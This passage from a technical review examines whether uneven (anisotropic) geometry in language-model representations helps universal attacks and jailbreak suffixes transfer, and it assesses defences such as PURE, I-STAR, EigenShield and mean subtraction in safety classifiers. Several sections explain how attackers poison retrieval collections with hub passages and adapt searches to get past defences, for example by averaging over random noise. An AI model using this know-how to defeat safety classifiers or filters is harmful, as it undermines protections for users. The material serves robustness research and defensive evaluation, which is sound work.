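CKA = (sum of all KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ) / √(sum of all Kᵢⱼ² × sum of all Lᵢⱼ²)

The standard definition of CKA subtracts the mean from the vectors first, but the formula printed here does not. Suppose 100 texts have unrelated vectors in two models, spread evenly over ten directions in each. The formula gives a score of about 0.09. Adding a constant offset to each model's vectors that raises the average cosine within each model to 0.5 increases the score to about 0.91, although the vectors are still unrelated apart from the offsets. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their high scores for independent models may reflect little more than an offset in each.

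Even after subtracting the mean, CKA can be high for unrelated embeddings, because 100 texts are few compared with thousands of coordinates. Two unrelated isotropic sets of 100 vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a CKA of about 0.98, since each vector's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the others. That may be why CKA reached 0.99 for some pairs of models between which soft prompts didn't transfer.

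### What would show that anisotropy drives transfer

To show that anisotropy itself helps attacks transfer, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of general similarity between models. They could compare pairs of models that are equally similar after the mean and top principal directions are removed, and check whether attacks transfer more often between the more anisotropic pairs. They would also need to control for how strong each attack is on its source model and how vulnerable the target is to direct attacks. Otherwise, they could mistake the target's general vulnerability for an effect of anisotropy.

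Researchers could test the claim more directly by measuring how far each attack suffix moves the representations in the source and target models along each model's own dominant directions. If the claim is right, suffixes that transfer should cause large movements along these directions in both models, while suffixes that fail to transfer should do so only in the source. Cancelling that movement in the target should then stop the attack, but cancelling an equally large movement in other directions should not.

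The 108 small models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained could be used for part of this work, because they differ much more in their output vectors than in their final representations. If triggers that change the next token transferred equally well regardless of the geometry of the output vectors, it would be hard to argue that uneven output vectors drive transfer. Testing the claim about a shared dominant direction in the final representations would require new models whose final representations are more anisotropic.

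## Does making representations more isotropic improve robustness?

If anisotropy makes language models vulnerable to universal attacks, making their representations more isotropic should protect them. Researchers have several ways to do this, and some have attacked the altered models. But nobody seems to have changed isotropy alone and then made new universal attacks against the altered model, so the evidence is indirect.

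### Changing vectors after the model computes them

The simplest method is to subtract the mean. An engineer averages the vectors of many texts to get m, then replaces each vector x with x − m. This removes the shared offset but does not change the variances.

Removing a principal component reduces the variance instead. If v is the direction of greatest variance, scaled to length 1, the engineer subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

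new x = x − (x · v) v

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from the vector (5, 2) leaves (0, 2). Whitening keeps all the directions but rescales them. It subtracts the mean, then divides each vector's coordinate along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, so that every variance becomes 1.

Suppose a set of 768-dimensional vectors has an offset of length 27.7. The standard deviation is 30 along one direction at right angles to the offset, and 1 along all the others. The methods then have these effects:

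| Method | Average cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| Subtract the mean | 0 | 0.003 |
| Remove the top component, keep the mean | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Subtract the mean and remove the top component | 0 | 0.999 |
| Whiten | 0 | 1 |

Removing only the top component raises the average cosine, because the offset then makes up more of each vector.

A linear next layer can cancel mean subtraction and whitening, so they matter mainly when the next step is not linear, such as the division by length in cosine similarity, or when training on the altered vectors leads to a different solution. Removing a component is more drastic because no later layer can recover the lost information.

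### Penalising uneven geometry during training

Another approach is to train the network to produce more even vectors. Rudman and Eickhoff developed a method called I-STAR, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ (1 − IsoScore*)

Training favors more isotropic representations when λ is positive and less isotropic ones when it is negative. The score covers the token vectors from all layers together, so training can change the geometry in whichever layers suit the task best.

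The I-STAR study fine-tuned BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine language tasks. With a negative λ, which lowers isotropy, 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task scored higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, five scored lower and one stayed the same. Most of the gains were below one point, and I-STAR had the advantage of an extra setting to tune. But scores also tended to fall as λ raised isotropy, so the main finding doesn't depend only on the best setting.

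Rudman and Eickhoff cite work by Mickus and colleagues (2024) showing that isotropy conflicts with clustering, which classifiers need. For example, if two classes of equal size have means a distance c on either side of the overall mean, the gap between them adds c² to the variance in that direction. When all 768 directions have variance 1, c can be at most 1. A shift of length 2, which is small next to the typical vector length of 27.7, would then be enough to move one class mean onto the other.

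Forcing a classifier's final vectors to be isotropic could therefore make it more sensitive to shifts that are small relative to those vectors. Text attacks might not become easier, though, because the network might also respond less to changes in the text. Rudman and Eickhoff did not attack their models.

### PURE

The best evidence that isotropy helps comes from *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a module called PURE. For each sentence, PURE takes the token vectors from the final layer and finds the direction v along which they are largest overall, as measured by the sum of their squared dot products with v. It then subtracts each token vector's component along v. An attention step without trainable weights mixes the resulting vectors, and their average goes to the classifier. The whole model is fine-tuned with PURE in place,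 on ordinary examples only.

Wang and colleagues mainly tested PURE on SST2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Their main attack, TextFooler, replaces important words with similar ones until the model's predicted label changes or no replacements are left to try. Accuracy under attack is the share of reviews the model still labels correctly. The table gives accuracies in percent.

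| Model | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PURE | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.09 | 90.88 | 6.32 | 30.37 |
| BERT-large | 93.08 | 91.71 | 8.84 | 29.87 |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.84 | 92.97 | 5.88 | 16.14 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.17 | 94.67 | 10.43 | 16.80 |
| DeBERTa-large | 96.54 | 94.95 | 9.88 | 37.78 |
| Qwen2.5, one component removed | 93.47 | 91.43 | 5.66 | 9.06 |
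| Qwen2.5, three components removed | 93.47 | 91.16 | 5.66 | 13.18 |

For BERT-base, PURE raised accuracy under attack by 24 points and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. It also helped on five other classification datasets. The largest gain was on a test of whether sentences are subjective, where accuracy under attack rose from 25.30 to 67.85 percent. On two sets of commonsense questions, it rose only from 3.68 to 11.62 percent and from 3.28 to 7.61 percent. PURE beat nine other defences against TextFooler on five of the six classification datasets.

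The gains were much smaller for Qwen2.5, the only model in the table that predicts the next token. Removing one component with PURE barely changed how often two other attacks, TextBugger and PWWS, succeeded. Removing three components helped against all three attacks, but removing five gave little further benefit and cut clean accuracy to 87.64 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that in generative models the attacker's changes spread over several components. They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would help larger ones.

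### What else PURE changes

PURE combines the removal with a new pooling step and finds the direction v with a randomised method that gives a slightly different result each time. Wang and colleagues tested these parts separately in BERT-base. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on SST2 and on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Version | SST2 (percent) | MRPC (percent) |
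|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.32 | 2.32 |
| New pooling only | 16.09 | 12.35 |
| Removal only | 10.27 | 7.83 |
| Both, with an exact direction | 24.49 | 3.86 |
| Both, with a randomised direction | 30.37 | 17.22 |

On both datasets, the new pooling alone helped more than the removal alone. On SST2, using both gained 24 points, while their separate gains add up to about 14, so the removal may be useful mainly with the pooling.

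Randomness accounts for about a quarter of the gain on SST2 and nearly all of it on MRPC. On MRPC, the exact version did worse than the new pooling alone. Its clean accuracy was only 75.77 percent, compared with 84.40 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, so it may have trained badly.

Random noise can protect a model without changing its geometry. TextFooler tries many small edits and keeps those that lower the model's confidence, and noise makes it harder to tell which edits work. AdvFooler, one of the nine competing defences, only adds random noise to the representations when the model is in use, and it raised accuracy on SST2 from 6.32 to 11.56 percent. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) also proposes adding noise to the embeddings of the user's text. One version uses "isotropic" noise, but the term refers to the noise, not the model's representations.

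It is also unclear how much PURE's removal step affects isotropy. Unlike standard principal component analysis, PURE does not subtract the mean first. Suppose a sentence has two tokens with the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1). PURE removes the horizontal direction, which the tokens share, while a standard analysis would pick the vertical direction, along which they differ. Depending on the sentence, PURE can therefore remove either an offset or a direction of high variance.

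Wang and colleagues estimated anisotropy in BERT-base from the cosines between unrelated tokens. It was 0.129 after ordinary fine-tuning. In the model trained with PURE, it was 0.002 just before the PURE module and 0.008 just after. Training with the module therefore made the earlier layers' output more isotropic, but the removal itself did not lower this measure. Within each sentence, the tokens became more alike, and their average similarity rose from 0.592 before the module to 0.895 after it. The new attention step may have caused this by mixing the tokens.

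The results are also limited because the attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and search for changes to each input separately. Wang and colleagues reran the attacks against every defended model, which is a fair test of ordinary robustness, but they did not try a universal trigger.

### Subtracting the mean in safety classifiers

Liang and colleagues tested a geometric correction against a universal attack. They trained three kinds of classifier to recognise harmful text from its embedding in sentence-t5-base, a model with a large offset. Their attack reduced the accuracy of all three to close to random guessing. Subtracting the mean from every embedding and rescaling the result to length 1 restored much of the lost accuracy, and in some cases nearly all of it. The correction also improved accuracy on unattacked text.

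The rescaling probably matters more than the subtraction, because each classifier could already cancel an offset through its constants. In this model, the part of an ordinary embedding that differs from the mean direction has a length of about 0.54. The strongest single-token addition that Liang and colleagues found shrinks it to about 0.35. Subtracting the mean and rescaling raises it to about 0.96, close to the length of 1 that an unattacked text has after the same treatment. But the correction can't undo a change in the direction of this part.

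Standardisation gave much less protection and sometimes made the classifiers worse. It subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation, which also evens out the variances. Liang and colleagues explain that embeddings normally vary little along the mean direction, so standardisation magnifies any movement there. For example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 along the mean direction and 0.2 along a direction that carries meaning. If an attack moves a vector by 0.1 along the mean direction, that movement is half the standard deviation of the meaningful direction before standardisation and five times it afterwards.

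This comparison supports a narrow version of the argument, in which the offset is the weakness, and counts against the idea that spreading variance evenly across directions is protective. But Liang and colleagues ran the comparison on only one embedding model and used additions they had found for the uncorrected embeddings. They do not report searching for new additions that work despite the correction. An attacker who knew about the correction could ignore the mean direction and search for text that moves harmful inputs to the harmless side of the classifier's boundary.

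### EigenShield keeps the dominant directions

Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *EigenShield*, take the opposite approach to PURE. They assume that a model's dominant directions carry meaning, and that attacks mostly add noise in the others. To separate the two, they use a result from random matrix theory. If n samples of p-dimensional noise have variance σ² in every direction, the largest variance measured in the sample should be about:

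σ² (1 + √(p/n))²

EigenShield selects directions whose variance exceeds a threshold, treating them as ones that may carry meaning. The threshold is 2.25 for 3,072 samples in 768 dimensions with σ² = 1. EigenShield ranks the selected directions by how stable they are under attack and keeps the most stable three quarters. It then projects each input embedding onto these directions and discards the rest.

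This filters noise without making the vectors more isotropic. If it kept 50 of 768 directions, for example, the IsoScore could not exceed 0.064, because the other 718 directions would have no variance.

EigenShield nevertheless reduced the success rate of suffixes made with Zou and colleagues' method from 85.67 to 16.92 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 70.29 to 12.08 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. These rates come from an automatic classifier of harmful language, so a filter that made the answers less coherent might also look like a good defence. For ordinary prompts, Darabi and colleagues report changes in toxicity, which don't show whether the answers remained useful.

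They call the attacks adaptive because each one refines its prompts step by step, but they don't say that the attacker optimised those prompts against the filtered model. They concede that no projection can stop an attack that lies along the directions it keeps. In a simulation, filtering cut the attack success rate from 80 percent to 5 percent when the attack directions were at right angles to the kept ones, but only to 45 percent when the smallest angle between them was 30 degrees.

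PURE removes a dominant direction and EigenShield keeps the dominant directions, yet both seem to improve robustness. They work on different layers and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. But isotropy can't explain both, and setting massive activations to zero made models less stable. Robustness probably depends on whether the discarded directions are the ones the attack uses.

### Objectives that aim for isotropy

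A newer training method penalises an offset and uneven variance at once. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), a method for learning representations without labels, includes a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. It projects them onto many random directions and checks whether the values p along each one look like samples from a standard normal distribution. The recommended test adds up the following quantity for several numbers t:

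(average of cos(tp) − e^(−t²/2))² + (average of sin(tp))²

The penalty is zero for a standard normal distribution. At t = 1, the average cosine should be 0.61 and the average sine 0. If the values have variance 1 but a mean of 1, the averages are 0.33 and 0.51, so the penalty rises. It also rises if the variance is above or below 1.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that image representations trained with this penalty were still not isotropic. They argue that an isotropic Gaussian is too strict a target, because its vectors' lengths are independent of their directions, while another part of the training objective ties the two together. *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026) applies SIGReg to text and describes it as discouraging highly uneven embeddings rather than enforcing a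 perfectly even spread. There appears to be no published test of how SIGReg affects robustness to attack.

Contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart, is more common in text embedding models. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), studies have found that this training improves isotropy, although more isotropy does not help on every task. Contrastive training doesn't always spread the vectors evenly. E5 was trained this way, yet it has a large offset and was among the easier models to attack with planted passages. To test whether contrastive training protects a model, researchers would have to attack the same model before and after the training.

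### Anisotropy can help the defender

Making a retriever more isotropic might make some attacks harder to detect, even though planted passages tend to succeed more often in retrievers with a high average cosine. *When Global Gating Is Enough* studies a check on documents before they enter a search collection. The system measures the share of several thousand test queries that would return each new document in their top ten, and sets the document aside if that share is too high. The attacker knows about the check and tries to make hubs that appear in the results for one topic's queries but not for many others.

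In the main test, the check caught every universal hub and, at the most important setting, every hub aimed at one topic. The paper's explanation is anisotropy. In the five embedding models studied, the mean query for a topic had an average cosine of 0.47 to 0.96 with the mean of all queries, so moving a document towards one topic also moved it towards the others. Checking each topic separately caught no additional hubs.

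But the most anisotropic model, e5-large, was also the hardest to defend. The check caught only 58 percent of its topic hubs. The check worked well in MiniLM, the most isotropic model, so more anisotropy doesn't always make hubs easier to detect. It also flagged 86 percent of natural hub documents, which someone would have to review separately.

Zhang and colleagues found that existing methods for reducing natural hubs in searches across images and text did not stop hubs that an attacker had aimed at a particular concept. A method that makes ordinary search results more even may therefore not stop deliberate attacks.

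### Why attacks must adapt to the defence

An attack built for the original model can fail on an altered model that is no safer. In the earlier linear classifier, subtracting 3w flips 99.7 percent of the positives. If retraining replaces w with a perpendicular vector u, subtracting 3w no longer changes any predictions, but subtracting 3u flips 99.7 percent of the positives.

The attacker therefore has to start again with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence filters or rescales the vectors, the search must account for that step when calculating how each change to the text affects the output. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over repeated runs. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 points hides a 1-point drop in the model's confidence, but averaging 100 runs reduces the noise to 0.5 points. PURE's results would be more convincing if the attacker had averaged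 over repeated runs, or if the random numbers had stayed fixed during the attack.

A defence may also slow a search without making it fail, so researchers should increase the number of attempts against every model until the success rate levels off.

### An experiment that isolates isotropy

Researchers could begin with a small model and a task in which universal triggers are known to work, such as BERT and sentiment classification. They would fine-tune it on the same data in five ways:

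| Version | Penalty during training | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None |
| Centred | On average cosine | Smaller offset, similar variances |
| More even | I-STAR with positive λ | More even variances |
| Less even | I-STAR with negative λ | Less even variances |
| Control | On distance from the pretrained weights | Equal constraint, similar geometry |

The researchers would set the strength of each penalty so that all versions have about the same clean accuracy. They would then measure the mean, the principal variances and the largest coordinates in every layer, because a penalty may fail to change the property it targets or may change others. When Rudman and Eickhoff penalised average cosine on SST2, for instance, BERT's IsoScore* was still only 0.004.

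Researchers would then make new universal triggers for every trained model, test them on unseen inputs, and also run attacks tailored to each input. If anisotropy specifically enables universal attacks, the triggers should work less well on the centred or more even version than on both the baseline and the control, and this drop should be larger than the drop for the tailored attacks. A drop only in the centred version would suggest that the offset is responsible.

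Each version needs several training runs, because two models that differ only in their random starting point can differ in robustness. If success rates typically vary by 5 percentage points between runs, a difference of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance, even with ten runs per version. Testing more sentences on the same models would not reduce this variation between runs.

The researchers could check the method by whitening a baseline model's final vectors and adjusting the next layer to compensate, which should leave every trigger's success rate unchanged. They should also measure how closely the gradients agree across inputs in every version of the model. If isotropy works by reducing this agreement, the versions with the largest drop in agreement should also have the largest drop in universal attack success.

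The same experiment would then have to start from pretraining, because fine-tuning can only adjust an existing geometry. Rudman and Eickhoff suggest using I-STAR at that stage. Pretraining small chat models with these penalties, then training them in the same way to refuse harmful requests, would show whether isotropy also affects jailbreak suffixes.
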